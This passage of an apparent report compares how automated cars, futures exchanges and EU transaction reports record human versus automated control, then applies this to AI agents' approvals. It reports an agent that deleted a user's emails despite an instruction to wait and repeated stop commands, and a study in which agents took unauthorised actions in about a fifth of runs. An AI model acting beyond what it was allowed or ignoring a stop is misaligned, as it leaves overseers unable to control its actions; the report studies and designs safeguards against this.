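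The UN's vehicle forum has not finished its own rule either. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) summarises a June 2026 draft that would require front and rear lamps on automated vehicles. The lamps would switch on automatically, only in fully automated mode, and manual switching would be prohibited. The working group was due to discuss further comments on 26 November. As of early December 2026, therefore, neither US federal law nor a UN regulation requires the lamps.

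The ban on manual switching is worth copying. If drivers could turn the lamps on themselves, anyone who wanted to use a phone would have a reason to do it. An AI agent's authority signal has the same weakness if the agent, or a person who wants to avoid blame, can enter "approved by a human" manually. This rule is hard to apply to trailers. One proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would mark them with foldable reflectors that have no connection to the vehicle's electrical system. The reflectors would work with any trailer, but someone would presumably have to fold them away when a human starts driving.

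Under the American draft, the lamps would be on only when an automated system is driving and nobody in the car is expected to watch the road. A Level 2 car could steer itself for an hour with its lamps off, because its driver remains responsible. The lamps therefore show who must pay attention, which is more useful to a police officer than knowing whether a computer is steering.

### Whether the lamps help

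The best argument for the lamps is that they would show police when a car is driving itself. Without them, an officer who sees someone playing a video game behind the wheel can't tell from outside whether that person is breaking the law or using a Level 3 system as intended. According to a September 2026 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, the lamps would also help emergency vehicles get through and make the public more willing to accept automated cars.

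Many people also want to know whether a car is driving itself, whether or not knowing changes what they do. Jack Stilgoe, a researcher at University College London, and colleagues surveyed about 4,800 people in Britain, and 87 percent agreed that it must be clear to other road users if a vehicle is driving itself. Only 44 percent of the experts they asked agreed.

Carmakers have worried that other drivers would bully a marked self-driving car. In 2016 Volvo planned to leave its self-driving test cars in London unmarked because one of its engineers expected people to brake hard in front of marked ones. Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) uses game theory to explain why people might take advantage of an automated car. A pedestrian who steps in front of a human driver risks being hit if the driver is drunk or distracted. If the pedestrian knows that the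 car is automated and will always stop, most of that risk disappears, so it makes sense to step out and make the car wait.

People do harass automated cars. The New York Times reported in 2018 that people in Arizona had attacked Waymo's test vans roughly two dozen times, throwing rocks at them and slashing their tyres. But those vans had no turquoise lamps, and the attackers recognised them by their roof sensors. Leaving the lamps off would hide only automated cars that otherwise look ordinary, such as a Mercedes with a person in the driver's seat.

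The most direct test of whether marking automated cars changes other drivers' behaviour found no effect. In *Effects of Marking Automated Vehicles on Human Drivers on Highways* (2020), Tanja Fuest and colleagues put 40 people in a driving simulator. Each met an automated car at roadworks, in a traffic jam and during a lane change, once with a marking and once without. The automated car kept strictly to German traffic rules. The marking made no difference to how closely people followed the car, when they changed lanes or how annoying they found it. Fuest and colleagues suggest that the car's cautious driving may already have shown people it was automated. They also note that people might behave differently after many encounters. Bullying, for example, could take time to develop.

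Pedestrians seem to manage without a signal as long as the car behaves normally. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues disguised a driver as a car seat and sent the car past pedestrians on a university campus. People who noticed the apparently empty seat mostly crossed as usual, except when the car moved into the crossing just as they were about to step out.

The lamp does not show that the car has detected a pedestrian or is about to stop, so pedestrians may trust it too much. Someone who assumes that an automated car has seen them is worse off than someone who waits for it to slow down. There is little evidence on how often people would make this mistake with the steady lamps now under discussion. NHTSA has not quantified any safety benefit and judges that it has too little information to make the lamps compulsory, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan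 Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026). On this evidence, bullying is a weak reason to ban the lamps, but the case for them rests more on police work than on safer crossings.

Smith found a more immediate threat in a Chinese shopping mall, where cars from more than one manufacturer had turquoise lights on their bumpers and mirrors although they offered only Level 2 driver support. If such cars show turquoise on the road, an officer's answer to whether the driver should be watching becomes "maybe no but also maybe yes". A car without lamps would also be ambiguous under the American draft, since it could have a human driver or be an automated car whose maker chose not to fit them.

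### The log that UN Regulation 157 requires

Every car approved under Regulation 157 must have a "data storage system for automated driving", which records changes in who is in control. A separate event data recorder stores measurements such as speed and braking from the last seconds before a crash. According to meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that the data storage system is mainly for monitoring safety and identifying when the automated system was in control, and that establishing liability is a secondary use.

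The system logs each time someone turns the automation on or off, and whether the driver turned it off with the dedicated control, by steering, by braking or by accelerating. It logs every takeover request with its cause, which may be a planned event such as a motorway exit, an unplanned event, a technical failure, or a driver who is unavailable or has unbuckled. It also records emergency manoeuvres, minimum risk manoeuvres, severe failures, detected collisions and moments when the system reduced or suppressed the driver's input.

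Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second, give or take one second. If several events share a timestamp, their order must still be clear. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version that was running, since an update could otherwise make it impossible to reproduce what the car did.

Once the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. The regulation sets no retention period, but a footnote suggests that space for 2,500 entries would cover about six months of use. By comparison, Anthropic took 72 days to discover the Philadelphia tip. The data must survive a serious crash, be retrievable without the car's main power supply and be protected against tampering. Investigators can read it through a standard electronic interface.

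Regulation 157 lets national law decide who may access the data. In Germany, section 63a of the Road Traffic Act lets the authorities that punish traffic offences demand it. The car's owner must also arrange for other people to get the data if they need it for a legal claim after an accident, so an injured cyclist can obtain evidence without depending on the manufacturer's goodwill. The Act sets a retention period of six months normally, or three years if the car was in an accident.

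### A takeover that ends in a crash

Suppose a Level 3 car on a motorway comes upon roadworks that are not on its map. It issues a takeover request, the driver grabs the wheel, and the car hits a barrier. The log might contain these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | System activated |
| 14:31:40 | Takeover request, unplanned event |
| 14:31:47 | System deactivated, driver override by steering |
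| 14:31:49 | Collision detected |

The log makes it implausible for the driver to claim that the car was driving itself when it hit the barrier, or for the manufacturer to claim that the driver had been in charge for the past half hour. It also shows that the driver responded within the ten seconds, so the system did not have to begin a minimum risk manoeuvre.

It is less clear how long the driver had control before the impact. The logged interval is two seconds, but if the two timestamps are each wrong by a second in opposite directions, the real interval could be close to zero or as long as four seconds. Four seconds might be enough time to brake, but half a second would not be. The event data recorder may narrow the range.

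The log does not show whether the driver understood the request or grabbed the wheel in fright, what was visible through the windscreen, or whether a better system would have detected the roadworks earlier. An investigator would want camera footage and perhaps the driver's own account, keeping in mind Plum and Shi's warning that the same movement can follow from different beliefs. Even complete evidence of who was in control would not settle who was to blame, because the system may have handed over control in a situation that nobody could have rescued.

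If a driver takes over just before a crash, a summary that gives only the mode at impact will read "manual", which is true but misleading. NHTSA's crash reporting order avoids this by covering crashes in which the automation was active at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. Investigators of AI agents need a similar window. If an agent fills in a payment form and a person clicks the last button, a record of only that click would leave out most of what happened.

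### Helpers nobody on the street can see

A person elsewhere may still be involved in driving a car with no one inside. In remote assistance, that person advises the car's software, while in remote driving, they steer and brake. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, uses remote assistance and compares it to phoning a friend. When a car encounters a confusing situation, such as a lane half blocked by cones, it can send a question to a remote worker, who sees the camera images and answers or suggests a path. Waymo says that its software stays in control and does not rely on the worker's answer alone.

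Such help can be frequent. Kyle Vogt, then head of Waymo's rival Cruise, said in November 2023 that Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2–4 percent of the time. In January 2024, a remote worker gave a Waymo car in San Francisco an incorrect instruction. The car ran a red light, and a moped rider braked and fell. A witness who saw the empty car run the light would reasonably have blamed the software.

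Turquoise lamps would not have corrected that impression. Under the American draft, the lamps would stay on while a remote adviser helped, because the automated system would still be driving and nobody in the car would have to watch the road. If a remote driver took over the steering, the automated system would no longer be in control, so the lamps should presumably go off, and a pedestrian would see an empty driver's seat and no lit lamps.

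German law relies on stored records rather than signals on the street to show who is driving. Its rules for driverless cars require a "technical supervisor", a person who can shut the automation down remotely. If the car can't continue within its normal limits, it can propose a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. In the terms used for AI agents, a manoeuvre the supervisor allows is an approved action, while the rest of the trip is permitted in advance. The Road Traffic Act requires the car's owner to store data whenever the supervisor intervenes, including the times of such approvals and any commands sent to the car from outside.

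The UN's newer rules may make such records more common. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. They include provisions on data storage, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, Regulation 185, on 30 July, and it will become law after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. A log of when the automation was on would not be enough for a remotely assisted car. An investigator of the San Francisco case would also need the car's question, the worker's answer and a record of what the software did with that answer.

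## How exchanges mark orders as manual or automated

While the log in a Level 3 car records changes of control, financial markets require a mark on each order or trade. On American futures exchanges, whoever sends an order must mark it as manual or automated. The European Union requires investment firms to identify the person or algorithm that decided on a trade and, in a separate field, the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out.

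### CME's manual order indicator

CME Group runs four American futures exchanges, where people trade contracts to buy or sell things such as oil, wheat or government bonds at a later date. Orders to buy or sell these contracts reach CME's electronic platform, Globex, as messages with numbered fields. Field 1028, the "manual order indicator", shows whether the order was manual or automated. CME has required the field since 5 June 2011 and wrote it into its Rule 536.B in October 2012, according to CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2012).

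The field takes a 1 for manual or a 0 for automated. Globex rejects a message with any other value, according to CME Group's *Point of Order Origination*, so a sender cannot mark an order as both or as unknown.

CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020) defines an order as automated if a computer generates it or manages its submission without human intervention. An order is manual if a person enters it directly, typically with a keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and the software immediately passes the whole order to the match engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers.

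An order can count as automated even if a trader typed it. Suppose a trader types an order for 500 contracts into software that sends them to the exchange in small batches over an hour. CME treats each batch as automated, because an algorithm generates the orders that reach the exchange. Some traders also use a "spreading" tool, which trades related contracts against each other to profit from the difference in price. They must mark the orders they type as manual and the tool's orders as automated, even if both belong to the same strategy.

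ICE Futures U.S. uses the same field with the values "Y" and "N". Under its *Tag 1028 ("Manual Order Indicator") Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a manual order is generally one that an individual "button pusher" submits, that reaches the exchange without delay, and whose terms no algorithm later changes.

Neither exchange's guidance directly covers a trader who clicks to release an order that a program has prepared. The phrase "button pusher" suggests that such an order is manual, since a person pushed the button and nothing changed afterwards. But both exchanges also classify "any order generated by a computer system" as automated. This gap is serious for AI agents because a prepared order that a person releases is an approved action. The mark has only two values, so an approved order must get the same mark as either an order the trader composed or one that nobody saw.

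The exchanges also differ in who fills in the field. ICE's software enters "Y" for people who trade through its website or mobile app, and they cannot set the value themselves. ICE's *Tag 1028 Endex FAQ* describes the same arrangement for the company's European energy exchange. Since June 2021, CME customers who send orders from an Excel spreadsheet have had to supply the value themselves in the formula or macro that places the order, according to CME Group's *Upcoming CME Direct Excel Order Entry Update* (2021). The accuracy of the mark on these orders therefore depends on whoever wrote the spreadsheet.

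Like the proposed ban on switching a car's turquoise lamps by hand, ICE's method prevents users from choosing the signal to suit themselves. But the software infers that a person is present only because the order came through the website or the app. If an AI agent operated the website for a trader, its orders would presumably also be marked "Y".

### The EU's two decision fields

EU investment firms must report their transactions to a national regulator. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, specifies 65 fields for each report. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision, and field 59 identifies the one responsible for execution. According to the regulation, supervisors need to identify the people and algorithms that make these decisions because they may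 be responsible for market abuse.

The investment decision is the choice to buy or sell a particular financial instrument, such as a share or bond. Execution covers which trading venue to use, which other firm, if any, to pass the order to, and any other conditions on how to carry out the order. A companion regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), also distinguishes algorithms that determine what to buy or sell from algorithms that execute orders.

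Firms identify people by nationality and a national identifier, such as a tax or passport number. For some countries, including Germany, the identifier combines the person's date of birth with the first five letters of their first name and of their surname. A German trader, Hannah Vogel, born on 4 March 1985, would appear as DE19850304HANNAVOGEL. For an algorithm, the firm makes up an identifier of at most 50 characters. The identifier must be unique to the set of code or trading strategy that makes up the algorithm, and the firm must use it consistently and never reassign it. A supervisor can therefore find all the trades that a firm attributes to one algorithm, but cannot tell from the identifier what the algorithm does.

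Firms fill in field 57 only if they made the investment decision themselves, either on their own behalf or for a client who had given them discretion. If the client chose the investment, they leave the field empty. Firms always fill in field 59, and according to guidance on Better Regulation, a legal information service, they enter "NORE" if a client or someone else outside the firm decided how to execute the trade.

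A trade may pass through several firms, each of which files its own report. In an example from ESMA, the European Securities and Markets Authority, one report lists a person or algorithm at Firm A in field 59, another lists Firm B's execution algorithm, and a third has "NORE". A supervisor has to combine the reports to see the whole chain.

Each field allows only one answer. If several people at a firm make an investment decision together, the firm must name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. The same applies to execution, whether the contributors are people, algorithms or both. Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder for a firm to shift blame after a trade goes wrong, but the report still omits the other contributors.

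The regulation has no such rule for an investment decision that a person and an algorithm make together. If a model recommends a share and a fund manager accepts it, the rule on several people does not apply, because only one person was involved. The firm could argue that the manager decided, since the trade needed the manager's consent. But if the manager accepts every recommendation within two seconds, a supervisor would learn more from seeing the algorithm named. As with CME's mark, the rules are least clear about actions that a person approves.

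### Planned changes in the EU and Britain

ESMA consulted on changes to the reporting regulation in October 2024 but then proposed none. Its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025) argued that the main burden on firms came from overlaps between three separate reporting regimes, which changes to one of them could not fix.

The wider review that followed leaves the decision fields unchanged for now. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) lists optional fields that supervisors should stop prioritising, including the one for short sales but not fields 57 and 59. ESMA wants to merge the three regimes so that firms report each trade once, but it has not decided which fields the merged report will contain. If legislators act quickly, it hopes to finish the new template by mid-2029 and have the system running in the second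 half of 2031.

Britain kept the EU's rules after Brexit and is now rewriting them. The Financial Conduct Authority's policy statement *PS26/15* (2026) reduces the number of fields in a transaction report from 65 to 52 from April 2028. It also changes how trading venues report on behalf of firms that the reporting rules do not cover. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026) describes a new code, "NPEX", meaning that a natural person made the decision but the venue does not have to identify them. *Improving UK transaction reporting*, by the law firm Katten, says the change was made because the requirement for personal details had discouraged some firms from taking part in the market and caused frequent errors.

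NPEX shows that a signal can indicate that a person made the decision without naming that person. A dental practice could likewise tell patients that a member of staff approved an email, and keep the receptionist's name in its own records. The disadvantage is that an investigator who needs the name has to ask the practice for it, and the practice must have kept it.

### One order under both sets of rules

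Suppose Hannah Vogel trades with her firm's own money. She decides to buy 500 futures contracts at no more than 80 euros each and gives the total and the price limit to an algorithm. The algorithm watches the market and chooses when to buy and how many contracts to buy each time. Its first order is for 40 contracts.

If this happened on CME, with the price in dollars, the order for 40 and every order after it would carry a 0. Vogel chose the contract, the total and the highest acceptable price, but the mark would be the same if the algorithm had chosen everything. Each message also includes an operator ID, which identifies a person or a team, so the exchange might still be able to trace the order to her.

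If the order were placed on a European exchange, the firm would put Vogel's identifier in field 57 because she decided what to buy. Field 59 is less clear, because the algorithm chose the timing and size, but Vogel's price limit was also a condition on execution. The firm would have to apply the criteria it had set in advance. Most firms would probably name the algorithm, but two firms could report the same order differently without either breaking the rules.

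The marks change if Vogel and the algorithm divide the work differently:

| What happens | CME mark | Field 57: investment decision | Field 59: execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogel types an order for all 500 contracts and sends it to an exchange she has picked. | Manual | Vogel | Vogel |
| Vogel sets the total and the limit, and an algorithm chooses the timing and sizes. | Automated | Vogel | Probably the algorithm |
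| An algorithm chooses what to buy, when and how. | Automated | The algorithm | The algorithm |
| An algorithm prepares the whole order and Vogel clicks to send it. | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on the firm's criteria |
| A client dictates every detail, including the exchange, and Vogel types the order. | Manual | Empty | NORE |

Unlike CME's mark, the EU's fields distinguish the second row, where a person chose the investment, from the third, where no person did. AI agents often work as in the second row. For example, the manager of the dental practice decides that patients should get a reminder, and the agent chooses the time and wording. If a reminder arrives at three in the morning, marking it only as "automated" would leave out the manager's decision, and marking it only as "human-approved" would leave out the agent's. Two fields would show that the manager decided to send reminders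 and the agent chose the time.

### How exchanges and regulators check the marks

A computer can reject an order marked with an invalid value such as "2", but it can't tell whether a "1" is true. CME says it checks the field "via audit". Customers also take certification tests before they connect their trading software. In one, described in CME Group's *User Help System*, an automated system sends a sample order with the value 0. Passing shows the software can set the field correctly, but not that it will always do so. ICE Futures U.S. does not reject orders that lack the mark, but warns that it may investigate them and take enforcement action.

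CME relies on stored messages for audits. Rule 536.B requires a record of every electronic message between a firm's trading system and Globex, including the manual order indicator. Firms must keep the record for at least five years. Its times must be accurate to at least a millisecond, and the person who enters an order must not be able to change them.

Clearing members, the firms that guarantee a customer's connection to Globex, bear much of the responsibility. They must produce the records on request and check with their customers that the indicator is correct. They must also take action if they know, or should have known, that a customer is entering it inaccurately.

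An auditor could catch some false marks by looking for contradictions. Under CME's rules, a team that runs an automated trading system can share one operator ID, but that ID may send only automated orders, so a message with a team's ID and a manual mark must contain a mistake. It would also be hard to believe that one trader had typed 40 "manual" orders sent within a second. CME's guidance does not describe how its auditors work, so they may or may not check timing this way, and the check would not catch an algorithm that sends three orders a day.

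EU firms must test their reporting process and regularly compare their reports with the trading desk's own (front-office) records. If the regulator supplies samples of the data it has received, firms use those for the comparison. They must check the accuracy of individual fields and promptly notify the regulator of any error. The comparison should catch a code that changed between the trading desk and the report, but it will not catch a false entry made by the trading desk, because both records will contain it.

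It is hard to tell how much the threat of punishment deters false marks. The guidance from CME and ICE does not include how many false marks their audits have found or what penalties followed. Fines for other reporting failures are weak evidence because those failures can be easier to detect. In January 2025, for example, the FCA fined the broker Infinox £99,200 for failing to submit 46,053 transaction reports. A regulator can find a missing report by comparing the firm's reports with other records of the same trades. Comparing price, time and quantity would not reveal a report that names a trader when an algorithm made the decision, because those details would still match.

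### What an accurate mark leaves out

A manual mark shows that a person entered the order, but not that they understood it. In May 2022, according to the FCA, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered the wrong figure and created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it. The rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had warned the trader, who could dismiss it without reading every warning in it. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024 over the weaknesses in its controls.

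An accurate transaction report would presumably have named the trader as responsible for the investment decision, although the trader never intended to sell nearly that much. The mark would help an investigator find the right person to question. The investigator would need other evidence to learn what the trader intended, such as the instructions the trader was working from and the warnings on the screen.

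An automated mark does not show whether an algorithm was allowed to do what it did. If a program buys ten times its limit, its orders carry the same 0 as those of a program that stays within its limit. In the terms used for AI agents, the mark covers both actions permitted in advance and unauthorised ones. The EU's algorithm code is more useful because a supervisor can ask the firm what that algorithm was allowed to do.

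Neither system has a value for undetermined actions, though the EU regulation has one for short sales, in which someone sells shares they do not own. If a firm has made its best effort and still can't tell whether a client's sale was short, it enters "UNDI", for information not available. The decision fields have no such code, so a firm that can't establish who made a decision must leave the field blank or name someone anyway. The short-sale field is the better model for AI agents.

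The sender of an order gives CME's mark to the exchange, and EU firms give theirs to a regulator. Neither set of rules requires anyone to show the mark to the other party to the trade. On many exchanges, buyers and sellers don't learn each other's names, because a central counterparty takes the opposite side of both trades. This secrecy does little harm in a futures market, since a contract bought at 80 is the same whether a person or an algorithm sold it. But a patient who receives a rude email from a dental practice may take it more seriously if a person approved it, and can't learn that from a mark that only a regulator sees.

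## What a user's approval of an agent's action covers

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an AI agent to review her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it started deleting messages anyway.

### Summer Yue's inbox

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's computer and can send messages, change files and run commands. Yue instructed it through WhatsApp. Her request ended with "don't action until I tell you to", according to a post that Willison (2026) reproduces along with a screenshot of the conversation.

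In the screenshot, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, the last time in capitals. The agent kept running commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb", she wrote in a post. The post drew almost 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026). The agent later reported that it had binned or archived hundreds of emails.

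Yue blamed "compaction". A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context, and when a long task fills it, the agent's software replaces older material with a shorter summary. Yue wrote that her inbox was big enough to trigger this and that her instruction was lost as a result. The routine had worked for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, which presumably never filled the context. That was evidence that the agent would wait while it could still read the instruction, but it didn't test whether the instruction would survive a longer task.

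Compaction could well explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it continued after Yue told it to stop, because those messages arrived while the deletion was under way. The software may not have passed them to the model until the deletion had finished, but Yue's explanation doesn't cover this.

The agent's explanation differs from Yue's, which is that compaction removed her instruction. In Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, Yue asks the agent whether it remembers the instruction, and it replies, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." If Yue is right, the agent must have found the instruction again in stored messages or agreed with her question. Models often agree with an upset user, so Yue's explanation seems more likely. A copy of the compacted summary would show whether the instruction was removed.

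The deletions were unauthorised because Yue had expressly ruled them out. The software had no approval prompt and would run a deletion command whether or not she had agreed to it, so her instruction could prevent deletions only if the model followed it.

### Limits in code and limits in words

An agent's software can block all deletions until the user clicks a button, or the model can have only a written instruction to wait. As long as the model follows the instruction, the user can't tell these arrangements apart.

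Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the source code of twelve open-source projects, including four companion agents and four ordinary assistants built on the same mechanisms. Companion agents are chatbots that people treat as friends or partners and that also have long-term memory, timers and tools. A companion might wake on a timer and decide whether to message a user who has gone quiet. If the user has asked it not to, some companions have code that blocks the message, while others leave the decision to the model. The user can't tell from the conversation which kind they have.

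The three researchers did not run the software or test whether users could tell the difference, so their finding covers only how the systems work. They left out commercial products because they couldn't inspect the code. They also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. These users typically added enforced limits only after something had gone wrong. Similarly, Yue discovered the weakness of her instruction when she lost her emails.

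An agent could display "Deleting is locked until you approve" when code enforces the limit, and "The agent has been asked to wait" when the limit is only an instruction. Yue might not have given the agent access to her real inbox if it had shown her the second message.

### How often agents go beyond their instructions

Yue's case is one of many. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorised. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, turned these cases into tests and varied them to produce 286 tasks in ten areas, such as office work, travel and finance.

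Each task has three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that would exceed the instruction. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent completes the task by finding the right fix, but exceeds its authority by also posting some of the user's code on the forum from the user's account.

The researchers ran every task in a simulated environment that did not block the forbidden actions, to see what agents would do when they could overstep. They tested four models, each at low and high reasoning settings, in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). That made 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on authority in 97.

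The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best combination to 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3 in its worst. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3 percent at the low setting and 19.1 percent at the high one). Agents also took an unauthorised action in 19.1 percent of the runs they completed, so finishing the job did not show that an agent had kept within its limits.

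Most of the time, agents exceeded what the user had allowed without an attacker's involvement. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 23.5 percent of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6 percent when the environment contained malicious instructions. They also overstepped about as often when the action did no direct harm as when it did. A safety test that counts only harmful outcomes would miss the harmless unauthorized actions.

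Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built the tasks from situations in which agents had already overstepped, so the rate for everyday errands could be much lower. But the judge looked only for the actions listed for each task, so it may have missed other oversteps and made the figure too low. The tasks were also short, with a five-minute limit, so the results are weak evidence about long jobs like Yue's.

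Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning setting and subject area, but it doesn't prove that asking caused the lower rate. The simulated user also refused every request to exceed the instructions, and real people are far less strict.

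### What users expect to approve

The agent in Yue's case ignored an instruction to wait, but people can also be unhappy with an agent that did what they asked. For *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, with made-up documents and a test email account. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

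| Task | Trust in the agent | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, though many thought the email was good enough. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases like this, where the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without consent. It differs from automation surprise in the cockpit because the user understands what the system did.

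The students least wanted to be asked about the file check, even though it had the highest stakes, since a mistake could mean submitting the wrong version of an assignment. The agent only recommended a file, which the student could check before submitting, whereas an email reaches another person and can't be taken back. The study can't separate the effects of these two features, and 20 students from one department are a small sample, but the difference on the email task was large.

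The students were asked to have the agent write the email and send it. One participant acknowledged telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought a person should have reviewed it first. In this report's terms, the student had permitted the email in advance but had not approved it, because they had not seen what it said. If the professor had received it with the label "approved by the student", the label would have been false.

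Users can also watch the agent work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, asked people to supervise an agent that used websites by clicking and typing. The sites contained 16 kinds of "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. Compared with people who used the sites alone, supervisors avoided ten kinds more often, four equally often and two less often. For pre-ticked boxes, the avoidance rate was 80 percent among supervisors and 33 percent among people who used the sites alone.

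Much of the improvement came from people stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. They were less aware of the manipulation, though, because their attention narrowed to what the agent was doing. One participant said of the products on a page, "I did not even see other ones." Eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, often missing some of them, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Someone who watches an agent shop and then approves the purchase has accepted that product at that price, but may never have seen a cheaper one beside it.

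### What an approval has to fix

To call an action "approved" is to claim that a person accepted a particular action and that the agent then carried out that same action. Suppose the dental practice's agent proposes to refund Mr Okafor £60 for a cancelled appointment and send him an apology. The receptionist clicks "approve". The claim will be true only if the click fixed the following:

1. **The effect.** The receptionist needs to know that £60 will leave the practice's account and an email will go out. The name of a program the agent wants to run would not tell them that.
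2. **The recipient.** The approval should cover one bank card and one email address. The name "Okafor" isn't enough, because the practice may have two patients called that.
3. **The amount.** Here it is £60, paid once. For a deletion, it would be the number of messages. Someone who agrees to "clean up the inbox" hasn't agreed to any amount, and may be thinking of a dozen adverts when the agent has selected 600 emails.
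4. **The time limit.** If the payment system is down on Monday and the agent tries again on Thursday, the practice may already have refunded Mr Okafor in cash. The approval should expire, and it should work only once.
5. **The exact version.** If the agent rewrites the apology after the click, the receptionist has approved a different email. The authority record should keep the text that was on the screen.

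An agent can execute something different from what the person approved, so something other than the agent has to check that the two match. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *Approve What, Exactly?* that European payment rules already require this check for two of the five items. When a payer confirms a remote payment, the confirmation code must be valid only for the amount and payee that the payer saw.

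A person can also leave some details open on purpose. The practice manager might allow refunds of up to £100 to any patient whose appointment the practice cancels this week. Kodathala and colleagues would have the manager sign the limits, including the number of uses and an expiry date, and require every other detail to match. The manager has permitted these refunds in advance, so a record that listed them as approved would be wrong.

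An action's effect is the hardest item to show in an approval prompt, because it can depend on what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but the prompt doesn't show that the agent copied individual invoices into the file several steps earlier.

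In a test of four kinds of prompt, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set, so the volunteers should have refused them.

| What the prompt showed | Wrongly approved | Rightly approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
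| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version put the restriction at the top and, above the buttons, a sentence saying what the file contained and where it would go. It did not label the request a violation, so the volunteers still had to judge whether it was one.

People clearly made fewer mistakes when the prompt gave more information. It is less certain that the arrangement helped, because the adjusted difference between the last two versions was 7.9 percentage points and the range of plausible values included no effect. With the best prompt, people took about twice as long as with the simplest and still approved almost a quarter of the requests they should have refused.

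### A display the agent does not control

If the agent writes the approval prompt, the user approves the agent's description of the action. That description may be wrong even if nobody means to deceive. A model that has lost an instruction, as Yue's apparently had, can't include it in the prompt.

Hossain and colleagues therefore take the text of the prompt from a separate monitor, which records the agent's commands and traces which files the agent made from which others. The monitor classifies each proposed action as allowed, a violation or unknown. "Unknown" means that the evidence is incomplete, much like the "undetermined" state of an action. The monitor detected 89.2 percent of the 120 violations in a test. Violations that it misses won't appear in the prompt, however clear the layout.

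Kodathala and colleagues also tie the approval to the action mathematically. They put a gateway, a program on a separate computer, between the agent and its tools. For the £60 refund, it would work as follows:

1. The agent requests the refund. The gateway turns the request into a standard description, Δ, which includes the tool, the card, the amount, the session and the time.
2. The gateway computes a digest, h(Δ), which is a short code that works like a fingerprint. If the amount changed to £61, the digest would be completely different.
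3. The gateway creates a card from Δ and shows it on the receptionist's phone. If the agent has added an explanation, it appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. The receptionist approves, and the phone signs the digest with a secret key that never leaves it.
5. The gateway carries out the description it has stored, once, before the approval expires.

If Δ′ is the action that the gateway carries out, the approval is valid only if

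h(Δ′) = h(Δ)

The agent can't change the refund after the click because it plays no further part in issuing it. Anyone with the matching public key can later verify the signature, so an investigator would not have to rely on the practice's account. The three researchers examined ten widely varying software packages for running agents and, by their reading, none produced an approval record that a third party could verify.

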